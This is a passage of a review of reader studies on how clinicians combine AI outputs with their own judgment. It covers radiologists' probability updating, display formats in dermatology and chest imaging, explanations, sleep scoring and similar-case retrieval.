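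| Radiologist's own probability | After an AI output of 2% | After 30% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 16% | 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 39% | 59% | 72% |
| 80% | 69% | 83% | 90% |

An AI output of 30% raises every radiologist's probability. The radiologist who started at 5% doubles her estimate, and the one who started at 80% raises hers slightly, even though the AI's figure is much lower.

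If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, she would be right to raise her estimate. But suppose the AI gives a probability of 30% because of a faint shadow that she has already examined and judged to be a rib. She should leave her estimate at about 5% or reduce it, but she raises it.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often this happens. For each unaided reading, they compared the AI's evidence on its own with its evidence after accounting for what the radiologist already thought.

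| How the AI's evidence compares | Share of readings | Change in average error after seeing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, and no stronger taken alone | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Same direction, but stronger taken alone | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Opposite directions | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

In the last group, a radiologist who treats the AI as independent adjusts her probability in the wrong direction, while in the middle group she adjusts it in the right direction but can go too far. The gains and losses almost exactly cancel. By the paper's estimates, the radiologists missed a large benefit, since following Bayes' rule would have reduced their error in all three groups, by about 8 points overall.

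A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that radiologists average the two percentages. A radiologist who thinks 5%, sees 30% and settles on 10% could be averaging with a low weight on the AI. Averaging would also lower her estimate when the AI's output is close to zero, as happened in the experiment. The two explanations differ for the radiologist who starts at 80% and sees 30%, because averaging would lower her estimate. Agarwal and colleagues tested their model against a rule of reporting the higher of the two probabilities, but not against averaging. Their equation summarizes radiologists' average behavior well, but it is weaker evidence of how they were thinking.

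### Whether the displayed probabilities were calibrated

The AI's probabilities were probably much too high for these patients. Agarwal and colleagues don't report a calibration test, but their tables show an average AI output of about 31% in the largest design, apparently for the two main findings. The expert panel judged those findings present in about 15% of cases, so a calibrated AI's average output would also have been about 15%.

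Part of the mismatch comes from how the panel defined a positive case. Lowering its cut-off from 50% to 30% would reclassify about 6% of cases as positive and raise the base rate to roughly 21%, which is still well short of 31%.

Inflated percentages don't explain the discounting, because the estimate of b already allows for radiologists rightly discounting them. Agarwal and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the panel found the condition at each level of output, rather than by the displayed percentage. If only 40% of patients with an output of 80% had the condition, the benchmark would treat that output as 40%. A radiologist who corrected for the inflation perfectly would get a b of 1.

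Inflation could still explain some of the harm from mid-range outputs. A radiologist who took the percentages at face value would often see 25% or 30% for a patient with only average risk, and raise her estimate without good reason. She had little reason to doubt the numbers, since radiologists had to answer a true-or-false question before starting about whether an output of 80% meant that 80 cases out of 100 would have the finding. Agarwal and colleagues say they take no position on whether radiologists reason badly or reason well from a misunderstanding of the AI.

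### Explanations for the discounting

Open distrust of the AI is an unlikely explanation. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in practice. However, radiologists who thought the AI was accurate could still have thought they were more accurate. Most of the participating radiologists would have been wrong to think this by the panel's standard, and the survey results don't show how many did.

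Confusion about the tool doesn't explain much either. Participants had to answer the comprehension questions correctly before they could begin, and only 2 of the 104 who left comments on the AI seemed confused by it. This rules out the possibility that many radiologists misread the display. It doesn't show that they knew how to combine the AI's percentage with their own estimates, a harder task that none of the questions covered.

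Weak incentives may account for a little of the discounting. In two of the designs, Agarwal and colleagues offered randomly chosen radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accurate probabilities. When reading without the clinical history, radiologists moved about 5 percentage points toward the AI if they were offered the bonus and about 3 if they were not. But a joint test of the bonus's effects on this measure was not significant (p = 0.17), and there was no sign that the bonus improved accuracy. The participants also agreed with the panel as often as the Stanford radiologists who had read the same X-rays for real patients, so they were probably making a normal effort.

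When the AI's probability was close to zero, radiologists lowered their own on average, so they didn't ignore the AI whenever its probability was below theirs. They might still be reluctant to rule out a disease, perhaps because a missed diagnosis can lead to a lawsuit, and so give reassuring outputs less weight than worrying ones. The model can't show whether they do, because it has a single b for upward and downward changes.

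A more serious possibility is that the radiologists themselves were poorly calibrated. Their reported probabilities averaged 23%, also well above the panel's 15%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after converting each radiologist's unaided probabilities into observed frequencies. The estimate of b rose from 0.26 to 0.60, and the estimate of d fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Because b is then only slightly below d, automation neglect as the paper defines it almost disappears.

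In the example, these weights would take the radiologist from 20% to about 78%, rather than 43%. This estimate isn't necessarily better, because the recalibrated model fits the data much less well and the conversion covers only the radiologists' unaided probabilities, not their final ones. But the figure of 0.26 is sensitive to how researchers interpret a number on a slider. The finding that radiologists ignore overlap holds after recalibration, as does the pattern of gains at low AI outputs and losses at mid-range ones.

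The experiment did not directly test whether radiologists knew the base rates. A radiologist who assumed that the AI starts from 50% would give an output of 80% a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 36. Even if she then applied Bayes' rule perfectly, her answers would produce a b of about 0.39, which isn't far from the estimate.

The same radiologist would treat an output of 30% as evidence against the disease, though, and lower her probability. In the experiment, the radiologists' average probability was instead higher with AI than without it when the AI's output was between 20% and 40%. This mistake therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a less specific ignorance of base rates remains possible. An experiment could test that by showing half of the readers the base rate next to the AI's output.

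Radiologists may also need more practice with the AI. Those who came back for four sessions did not move noticeably further toward it in later ones, but this is a short period. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed radiologists in a hospital system for longer. They at first rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), but only 12% by the second year.

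### Hiding the AI's output on some cases

Because mid-range outputs did harm, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether it would be better not to show them. For each case, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist with AI. When the AI's output was close to zero, radiologists did better with AI than without it, but the AI alone did best. When the AI's output was uncertain, radiologists alone did best.

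The best policy therefore rarely combined radiologists' judgment with the AI's output. For airspace opacity, if missing it is harmful enough, the policy would involve radiologists in 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the AI's output. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, the best policy would show them the output far more often.

This calculation assumes that radiologists would read an X-ray the same way if the hospital hid the AI's output only on difficult cases. They might read it differently if they worked out that a missing output means the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could change what radiologists expect about a case, and leave the question to later work.

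### Which radiologists benefit

The effect of AI might also vary widely between people even when the average effect is zero. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, reanalysed data from 140 of the radiologists on 15 findings. They measured error as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a radiologist's probability and the panel's average. The largest reduction in a radiologist's error with AI was 1.4 points, and the largest increase was 1.3. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14, so these effects are modest but not trivial.

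Neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology nor previous use of AI predicted who would benefit. Unaided skill was not a reliable predictor either, although earlier studies had suggested that weaker readers benefit more.

Yu and colleagues show how researchers can find a relationship between unaided error and benefit from AI when none exists. If a radiologist has an unlucky day and misreads several X-rays that she would normally get right, she looks unskilled. When she reads the same X-rays with AI and does as well as usual, the AI appears to have helped her. To avoid this problem, Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another. When they used the same patients for both, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add roughly 0.36 points of benefit. With separate patients, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

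The size of the AI's error was a better predictor of how radiologists' performance changed. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which happened in only 371 readings, they got worse by 16.8 points.

Radiologists got worse by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but improved by 2.7 points when it was too low by the same amount. An underestimate could help a radiologist whose own probability was even lower, because moving toward the AI would also bring them closer to the panel. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from these figures, because the AI tends to be wrong on particular kinds of cases. The harm from overestimates fits the evidence that mid-range outputs push radiologists' estimates up when the finding is absent.

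Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, studied all 227 radiologists and asked whether it helps them to know how accurate they are. He compared each radiologist's average confidence in her yes-or-no answers with the share that were correct. Someone who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points. This measure is narrower than calibration in the usual sense because it can miss overconfidence on some answers that is offset by underconfidence on others.

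Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from AI. One standard deviation on this measure went with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points in accuracy. Among radiologists with similar gaps, the less accurate ones gained more, by about 0.7 points. The average gain was only 0.5 points, from 90.1% to 90.6%, so these differences are large in comparison. (Martin counts correct yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, which may be why he finds a small average gain.)

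Neither relationship was significant when Martin looked at it alone. The more accurate radiologists also tended to have smaller gaps, so the two effects partly hid each other. The evidence is fairly weak, although a radiologist who knows how often she is wrong would plausibly be better at judging when to give way to the AI. The result for confidence was not significant in several checks, including the largest design alone, and the analysis can't show that teaching radiologists about their own accuracy would help them use AI.

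### Endoscopists who looked closer to Bayesian

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about clinicians in a colonoscopy study, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. They asked 21 endoscopists to diagnose 504 lesions from video clips. The main question was whether each lesion was an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists first watched the clips without the AI's diagnosis, then watched them again with it at least two weeks later. The researchers checked the diagnoses against laboratory examination of the tissue.

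The AI put a label on the video and displayed no percentages. The label could switch from frame to frame between "adenoma", "non-adenoma" and messages that the AI had no answer yet. The endoscopists rated their own confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", and then rated the AI's apparent confidence on the same scale.

In a study by Reverberi and colleagues, the AI's advice roughly tripled the odds that endoscopists agreed with it. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.5 times as high as without the AI when its advice was right, and fell by almost half when it was wrong. Overall, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by 39%, and the endoscopists with AI did better than either the endoscopists or the AI alone. The researchers found that the endoscopists took account of how reliable their own opinion and the AI's seemed on each lesion, and described this as "Bayesian-like".

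The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things. Reverberi and colleagues tested whether endoscopists gave more weight to the AI when it seemed more reliable and they were less sure. A radiologist with a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88 could pass that test. After an AI output of 80%, she would move by 22 percentage points if she started at 50%, but by only 11 if she started at 5%. Agarwal and colleagues applied a much stricter test, which was whether radiologists moved by the right amount. That test requires numerical probabilities, which we don't have for the endoscopists, so they too may have underweighted the AI or ignored the overlap between its information and their own.

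The endoscopists did become more accurate, however, while the radiologists on average did not. Some of the endoscopists' gain may have come from having already seen each clip once before seeing it with AI. They also had a different task, which was to classify a lesion that the system had already found and marked. The radiologists were looking for findings that most of their patients didn't have, so any unwarranted rise in their estimates was likely to be an error.

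The display may also have contributed. A label that keeps switching between two diagnoses clearly signals that the AI is unsure about the lesion. A figure of 30% next to an X-ray is harder to interpret, because the radiologist needs to know the base rate to tell whether it should raise or lower her estimate. But every radiologist who had AI saw percentages and every endoscopist saw labels, so the results show how clinicians used each display, and not whether they would have done better with another.

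## Reader studies that show one model's output in different forms

To learn whether clinicians would do better with a different display, researchers have to show them the same model's output in several forms. Tschandl and colleagues did this for skin lesions, with far more readers than later studies. Their experiment is still the clearest evidence that the form of the output matters.

### Four displays for seven diagnoses

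The 302 raters came from 41 countries. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, a quarter were training in dermatology and 13% were general practitioners. They rated images online in batches of 28, with four images for each of the seven diagnoses. For each image they chose a diagnosis, then saw one display of the model's output and could change their answer. The main experiment produced 13,428 ratings.

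The same neural network produced three of the displays: multiclass probabilities for seven diagnoses, a single probability of malignancy, and similar cases. The fourth display showed how often, as a percentage, 511 raters in an earlier study had chosen each of the seven diagnoses. Every rater in this study used all four displays, each on different images.

| Display | Accuracy | Mean time to answer |
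|---|---|---|
| AI multiclass probabilities | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI malignancy probability | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| AI similar cases | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Crowd percentages | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

Raters took 5.6 seconds on average without support, so only the display of similar cases slowed them down. The network retrieved the four closest images for each diagnosis, 28 in all. Because there were always four melanomas and four moles, raters couldn't infer the network's prediction from the mix and had to compare the pictures by eye. They enlarged fewer pictures as the experiment went on. Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge that other retrieval displays might work better.

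With the multiclass probabilities, the raters matched the network's accuracy but did not exceed it. The network's accuracy on the benchmark was 77.7% when each diagnosis counted equally, as it did in the batches. Tschandl and colleagues also report a combination of people and AI that was more accurate than either alone. They produced it by computer, averaging the network's percentages with the votes of small groups of raters, rather than by having clinicians look at a display. The combination was 81.0% accurate, against 76.9% for the network alone on the same images.

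### Whether the display has to match the task

Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the display should suit the task. Their raters had to choose among seven diagnoses, but a malignancy probability only separates the three malignant ones from the four benign ones. Suppose a dermatologist mistakes a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma. Seeing "Malignant: 84%" gives her no reason to change her answer, because both diagnoses are malignant, but seeing 70% for melanoma and 9% for basal cell carcinoma does. Either display could have corrected her if she had mistaken the melanoma for a mole.

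This explanation is convincing, but it means that the displays differed in content as well as form. Raters who saw one probability had less information than raters who saw seven.

A malignancy probability may suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy, and there is some indirect evidence for this. Raters who switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis did so at an average cut-off of about 17%, although nobody had told them how accurate the network was. If they took the percentages at face value, this cut-off would suit people who consider a missed cancer about five times as bad as a false alarm. It was also closer than 50% to the cut-off that best separated malignant from benign lesions when sensitivity and specificity (the share of benign lesions correctly called benign) count equally.

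Tschandl and colleagues tested treatment decisions with multiclass probabilities, but they didn't ask raters to make biopsy decisions using the malignancy probability. Eleven physicians reconsidered lesions they had previously examined in person, without knowing that the patients had been their own. With the AI's percentages, they switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no offsetting increase in errors on malignant ones. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%.

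This test was small and had no group that reconsidered the cases without AI. It also included only lesions that a doctor had removed, so it was well suited to finding unnecessary operations. Still, multiclass probabilities seem to have helped with both kinds of decision. To find out whether a malignancy probability is better for biopsy decisions, researchers would have to give each display to different physicians and ask only whether they would remove the lesion.

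The experiment also had no condition that showed only the model's top diagnosis. Raters might have improved just as much if they had seen only the word "melanoma", so the 13-point gain is not necessarily due to the percentages. The best evidence that raters used the percentages comes from the cases where they changed their minds.

### When raters changed their diagnosis

Raters whose first diagnosis differed from the network's top choice switched to it 685 times and did not switch 628 times. They were more likely to switch when the network gave its top choice a much higher percentage than it gave their diagnosis. They almost never switched to a diagnosis other than the network's top choice. When they kept their own diagnosis, the network had usually ranked it second or third.

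Raters were fairly good at deciding when to switch to the network's answer. If they had switched in a random half of these disagreements, their accuracy would have been roughly 71%, about halfway between their own and the network's. They reached 77.0%, so they must have accepted correct advice more often than wrong advice.

The percentages may partly explain the result, because a top-one label doesn't show how close the second diagnosis came. But raters could produce the same pattern without looking at the numbers. The network probably gives its highest percentages to lesions with obvious features, and a rater who has misjudged an obvious lesion might change her answer as soon as she sees the correct diagnosis.

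Raters also switched less when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the rater gave it faster than her own average, rather than asking raters how confident they were. Raters changed 14.7% of their confident answers and 37.5% of the others. Speed is a crude measure of confidence, since some people are slow and careful even when they are sure.

The least experienced raters changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for those with more than ten years' experience. They also gained more from the AI, although the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18). The statistical artefact that Yu and colleagues found in studies of radiologists' skill is less likely to be a problem here, because a rater's years of experience don't depend on her luck with particular images.

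The most experienced raters gained 13.4 percentage points on cases where they were not confident and nothing on cases where they were (−0.7 points, 95% confidence interval −6.8 to 5.4). Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts who are confident should ignore the AI or not use it at all. Even when confident, these experts changed their answer in about 30% of their disagreements with the network, so the changes seem to have done about as much harm as good. But the group had only 15 raters, and the interval includes a useful benefit, so the result only weakly supports a general rule.

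The benefit also depended on the diagnosis and was largest for pigmented actinic keratoses and intraepithelial carcinomas, where accuracy rose by 31.5 points. These lesions made up a seventh of each batch but only 43 of the 1,412 images in the collection, more than half of which showed ordinary moles. The average gain in a clinic could therefore be quite different from 13 points, even if clinicians responded to the display in the same way.

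### Multiclass probabilities with planted errors

In a separate experiment, 155 raters saw only multiclass probabilities. Each test had 17 images, and the network's output was deliberately faulty for two of them. The median rater gained 9.5 percentage points from the network's real output and lost 6.3 points when the output was faulty. Raters at every level of experience, including experts, were vulnerable to the faulty output.

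Going by these medians, the losses would cancel the gains if about 60% of the outputs were faulty. This estimate is rough because medians don't combine in this way and the network's real output already included some mistakes.

The planted errors were also unusually persuasive because they gave a wrong diagnosis the correct one's high percentage, putting it far ahead of the other diagnoses. When a network makes a real error, the wrong diagnosis usually leads by less, so raters might resist more of these errors.

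This experiment used one display, so it can't show whether raters would have been safer with a top-one label or with similar cases. Other researchers have tested boxes and heatmaps against planted errors.

### Adding a score and an overlay

The malignancy probability failed because it gave raters too little information for their task, but a study of chest X-rays suggests that more information doesn't always help. In *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces on Lung Nodule and Mass Detection*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) asked ten radiologists to look for nodules and masses on 140 X-rays. They worked without AI or with one of three displays from the same commercial product, with a four-week washout.

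| Display | Radiologists' AUROC | P value compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text | 0.87 | Below 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Only the plain text significantly improved performance, but eight of the ten radiologists preferred the display with all three elements. A hospital that chose a display based on its radiologists' preferences would probably have picked one that did not measurably improve their accuracy.

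It is less clear that the score and the overlay did harm. The P values compare each display with no AI, not with the other displays, so a significant result for one and a non-significant result for another don't prove that the first is better. The AUROC fell by as much with the text and score as it rose with the text alone, but the fall was far from significant, which suggests that the effect of the score varied widely between readers or cases.

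Two details of the design may help explain the results. Tang and colleagues gave readers only 25 seconds per case, according to a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) record of the study, which may have been too little time to use a more complex display. The software also showed the score and overlay only when it found something, so the three displays differed only on X-rays that the AI flagged, and any real advantage of plain text probably came from those X-rays. For example, radiologists may have dismissed some true nodules because the score was low, but the published averages don't show whether this happened.

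The case counts also differ between sources. The journal abstract lists 81 X-rays with nodules and 59 normal ones, while the summary of a conference poster Tang presented later in 2023 lists 59 positive and 81 negative. The abstract is more likely to be right, because it also describes how the team confirmed each group, with tissue samples for the nodules and CT scans for the normal cases. This matters little for the main result, since the AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of positive cases.

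### Marks on mammograms

Radiologists reading mammograms used computer marks long before the current generation of AI. *Efficacy of Mammographic Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Predicting Pathologic Complete Response* describes an older product that puts a triangle on suspected calcifications, an asterisk on a suspected mass and a cross where it finds both. Like a top-one label, each mark looks the same whether the finding is borderline or striking.

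In a study cited by the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks that computer-aided detection placed on mammograms. Most of the marks were false, so this rate alone doesn't show extreme discounting. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* used a system set to produce an average of 2.5 false marks per case. At that rate, if 6 in 1,000 screened women had cancer (a hypothetical figure), a radiologist would see about 2,500 false marks for every 6 cancers and would be right to reject more than 99% of the marks.

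Grading the marks can make them more informative. In the study of variable-size prompts, a larger mark meant a higher estimated likelihood of cancer, and readers were more likely to recall a woman for further tests when the mark was larger. The size of the mark may have influenced them, but larger marks tended to be on lesions that looked more suspicious anyway. The study had no group with marks of a single size, so it can't separate these explanations.

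Graded scores are now common. One current mammography product outlines a suspicious area and gives it a score from 0 to 100%, and a lung nodule tool described by RSNA uses a scale from 1 to 10. These scores help a radiologist compare findings, but they are not necessarily probabilities. A nodule with a score of 10 is in the highest risk category but is not certain to be cancer.

Another option is to hide the marks until the radiologist asks for them. In *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) compared automatic prompts with an interactive system, in which radiologists could query a spot they found suspicious and see any mark there, along with a score for how suspicious it was.

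Hupse and colleagues measured performance with a variant of the AUROC that also accounts for whether the reader found the right location. Readers scored 0.57 without help and 0.62 with the interactive system (P = 0.009), and automatic prompts made no difference. The improvement is notable because the interactive system responds only to queries, so it can help a radiologist judge a mass she has noticed but can't alert her to one she has missed. It also spares her from seeing false marks in places she never found suspicious.

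The interactive version differed in timing and also gave a score, so the improvement could have come from the score, from the radiologist's control over when to see it, or from both. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* often wanted this kind of control, so that they could form their own impression before switching on the AI's output.

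### Adding an explanation to the same recommendation

More recent studies have compared a recommendation alone with one accompanied by an explanation. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, asked 20 radiologists in the Netherlands to assess lung nodules on seven CT scans, first without AI and then with it. All saw the location of each nodule the AI had found, its classification as benign or malignant, and a confidence rating. Half also saw a list of the nodule's characteristics, such as diameter and edge shape.

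The explanations had no clear effect on decisions. Across both groups, the radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimated probability of cancer in 32 and their advice on follow-up in 12. None of these rates differed significantly between the groups, but with only ten radiologists in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Trust in the AI fell significantly among the radiologists who received the explanations. Some had noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with similar listed characteristics. Participants believed these characteristics came from the AI, but two expert radiologists had written them by hand. Ewals and colleagues point out that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the AI could have been inconsistent. However, the model may have been responding to image features that weren't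 on the list, so the apparent inconsistency is not good evidence about its reliability.

The confidence ratings, which both groups saw, were also easy to misread. Malignant classifications rated "high" confidence were correct for 38% of nodules, while benign classifications rated "low" confidence were correct for 94%. The exact figures were on the screen, but a radiologist who looked only at the small bar graph beside them could easily have trusted the less reliable prediction more.

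Radiologists changed their estimate of the probability of cancer in 32 cases, raising it in 24 of them. Because every scan came from a patient with lung cancer, the study could hardly show how greater suspicion might harm healthy patients. The number of correct answers about follow-up rose slightly, from 94 to 100 out of 140.

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covered seven medical imaging studies of explanations and trust, which is a poor substitute for measuring what clinicians do. Four found that explanations were associated with greater trust, two found little or no effect and one was inconclusive.

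In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026), ten radiologists judged how far lung cancers had spread, saw a recommendation from a simulated AI, and then saw one of three kinds of explanation: a heatmap, a plot of features or a decision tree. They said all three would make them more willing to adopt the AI than a recommendation alone, but only one radiologist changed a staging decision after seeing an explanation. Each read just three cases and had already had a chance to revise after the recommendation, so there may have been few decisions left to change.

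### Transparent and opaque help for sleep scorers

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) report a larger benefit from transparency in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*. Eight professional sleep scorers searched overnight recordings for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. The opaque version of the assistance showed them only the stretches where the AI suggested an arousal. The transparent version also showed the AI's confidence at each moment, the cut-off it used and the signals that had most influenced it. The scorers used each version either from the start or to check a recording they had already scored alone.

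The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked events that are real with the share of real events that the scorer marks. A perfect score is 1. They divided the scorers' F1 by the AI's F1 on the same recording.

| Type of assistance | Scorers with AI | AI alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, as a later check | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Opaque, as a later check | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
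| Transparent, from the start | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Opaque, from the start | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Kraft and colleagues conclude that transparent assistance improved performance by about 30% when scorers used it as a later check, based on the difference between 0.69 and 0.90. But the scorers' own F1 was only about 13% higher. The rest of the difference arose because the AI did worse on the recording that the team used for transparent assistance. When scorers had help from the start, their F1 was lower with the transparent version.

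Even the 13% is uncertain, because each row of the table comes from a different patient's recording. All eight scorers used transparent assistance on one recording and opaque assistance on another, so the second may have been harder for people to score. A stronger design would have swapped the displays for half of the scorers.

The measured benefit of the AI also depends on which annotations are treated as correct. The F1 scores in the table use the hospital's original annotations, which came from the same dataset that the researchers used to train the AI. The scorers' average F1 against these annotations rose from 0.42 to 0.56 when they checked their work with the AI. The average was 0.57 both with and without the AI when the researchers instead used a consensus that combined the hospital's annotations with the scorers' own unaided work. The scorers found more of the real arousals but also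 accepted more false ones. The AI may therefore have moved them closer to one hospital's way of scoring without making them more accurate in general.

Scorers took much longer with transparent assistance. The median time for scoring and then checking a recording was 66 minutes with the transparent version and 38 with the opaque one. When scorers had help from the start, the times were 36 and 18 minutes. Part of the difference was due to the instructions, which required scorers to engage with the explanations. Scorers also became faster with practice.

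The scorers nevertheless preferred the transparent version, rating its usefulness 9.0 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the opaque one. One scorer, who accepted most of the AI's suggestions when checking recordings, thought the AI had marked 95% of the arousals correctly, but about two-thirds of its marks were false by the consensus standard.

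## Reader studies of retrieved similar cases

The raters in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment did not benefit from seeing similar cases, but their display always contained four images of each diagnosis. Most other retrieval systems show the closest cases regardless of diagnosis, so the reader can both compare the pictures with her patient's and count how many cases have each diagnosis. Trials of these systems have mostly found improved accuracy, but it is less clear whether readers compare the pictures or just adopt the most common diagnosis.

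### How retrieval works

A neural network turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers that work like coordinates. Developers train the network to place images with the same diagnosis or visual pattern close together, then compute a vector for every image in the database. When a clinician submits a new image, the software computes its vector, finds the nearest stored vectors, and displays the corresponding images and diagnoses.

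Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, used vectors of 1,792 numbers and compared them by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

In a hypothetical example with only two numbers per vector, the new lesion is at (3, 4). A stored melanoma at (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and a stored mole at (5, 0) has a similarity of 15/25, or 0.60, so the melanoma ranks higher.

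Suppose the seven nearest lesions are five melanomas and two moles. The melanoma share, 5/7 or 71%, isn't a calibrated probability of melanoma, partly because seven cases are a small sample. Even if only half of all lesions with this appearance were melanomas, at least five of the seven would be melanomas about 23% of the time.

The share also depends on what is in the database. About 11% of the lesions in the Zurich team's database were melanomas, so odds of 5 to 2 there correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 20. In a clinic where only 2% of photographed lesions are melanomas, the same ratio would give a 29% probability of melanoma, assuming that each kind of lesion looks the same in both places.

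Counting neighbours also ignores how similar they are to the patient's lesion. The software will return seven cases even if nothing in the database looks much like it. Developers could calibrate the count by checking, for example, how often new lesions with five melanomas among their seven neighbours turn out to be melanomas.

### The Zurich dermatology study

Gassner and colleagues trained a network to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion, then computed a saliency map for each image. They retrained the network with the map as an extra input alongside the image's colours. This raised the share of nearest neighbours with the correct diagnosis from 77% to 84%, averaged over the seven diagnoses.

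One experienced dermatologist and eight residents each diagnosed 100 images without the system, then diagnosed the same images at least a day later with the six nearest cases and their diagnoses alongside. The team rotated the images by 180 degrees to make them harder to remember. Readers never saw the saliency maps, so the study tests only the display of similar cases.

| Measure | Alone | With similar cases |
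|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence when right, out of 5 | 3.35 | 4.03 |
| Mean confidence when wrong, out of 5 | 2.72 | 2.90 |
| Melanomas missed, out of 64 | 21 | 14 |
| Other lesions called melanoma | 171 | 81 |

The readers corrected 224 wrong answers, about two-thirds of their initial errors, and changed only 20 right answers to wrong ones. They could have achieved this without comparing any pictures, because the most common diagnosis among the six neighbours was correct 89.2% of the time. Always copying that diagnosis would have made readers more accurate on average. Only the dermatologist and one resident were more accurate than that 89.2%.

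The count of 20 correct answers that readers changed to wrong ones may also make the display look safer than it was. In 12 of them, the reader switched to the neighbours' majority diagnosis, which is harmful deference. The majority was wrong for only about 97 of the 900 images, and Gassner and colleagues don't report how many of those the readers had initially diagnosed correctly. If readers had diagnosed half of them correctly, they gave up about a quarter of those correct answers to follow the majority.

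Some of the improvement may have come from readers learning which diagnoses were common in the test. Almost 80% of the images showed ordinary moles, so a reader who answered "mole" every time would have scored above the unaided average. Seeing so many moles could have made readers less inclined to diagnose melanoma. Everyone also did the unaided reading first, so the aided reading had the advantage of a second look after a short break.

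### Trials in lung CT

Interstitial lung diseases are a large group of disorders that inflame or scar the lungs. Many look alike on CT, and some are rare, so radiologists often search textbooks or the internet for similar cases.

In *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), eight readers assessed scans from 80 patients without retrieval, then again two weeks later with the three most similar scans shown for each patient. Accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, and improved for every reader, although their experience varied. Agreement between readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.32 to 0.47. The test patients came from the same database as the retrieved cases, so the system might do less well at another hospital.

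In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022) found that an image search tool improved readers' speed more than their accuracy. Four residents and four more senior radiologists each read 27 scans without the tool and 27 different ones with it. With the tool, they marked a region of the lung, and the software searched more than five billion stored image patches for similar patterns. It also listed possible diagnoses and linked to reference articles. Readers could use other sources with or without the tool.

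The "overall" accuracy reported in the abstract, 34.7% without the tool and 42.2% with it, covers only the readings in which a radiologist looked something up.

| Readings | Accuracy without the tool | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 | 58.3% of 60 |
| Looked something up | 34.7% of 95 | 42.2% of 154 |
| All | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 |

Accuracy rose by five to eight points both in the cases radiologists looked up and in those they diagnosed unaided, but by less than two points overall. This is probably because the tool led radiologists to look up moderately difficult cases that they would otherwise have diagnosed unaided. Moving these cases from one group to the other can raise the average in both, even if nobody becomes more accurate. Residents' overall accuracy barely changed (48.1% to 48.6%), while senior radiologists' rose from 41.7% to 44.9%.

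Average reading time fell from 279 seconds without the tool to 222 seconds with it, or 20%. Röhrich and colleagues report a 31.3% reduction from a model that adjusts for whether the radiologist looked something up. But reading time also fell from 186 to 115 seconds when radiologists looked nothing up, and the tool can't have directly helped them in those cases. Those cases may have been easier, and the radiologists also had 9 to 15 more months of experience by the time they used the tool.

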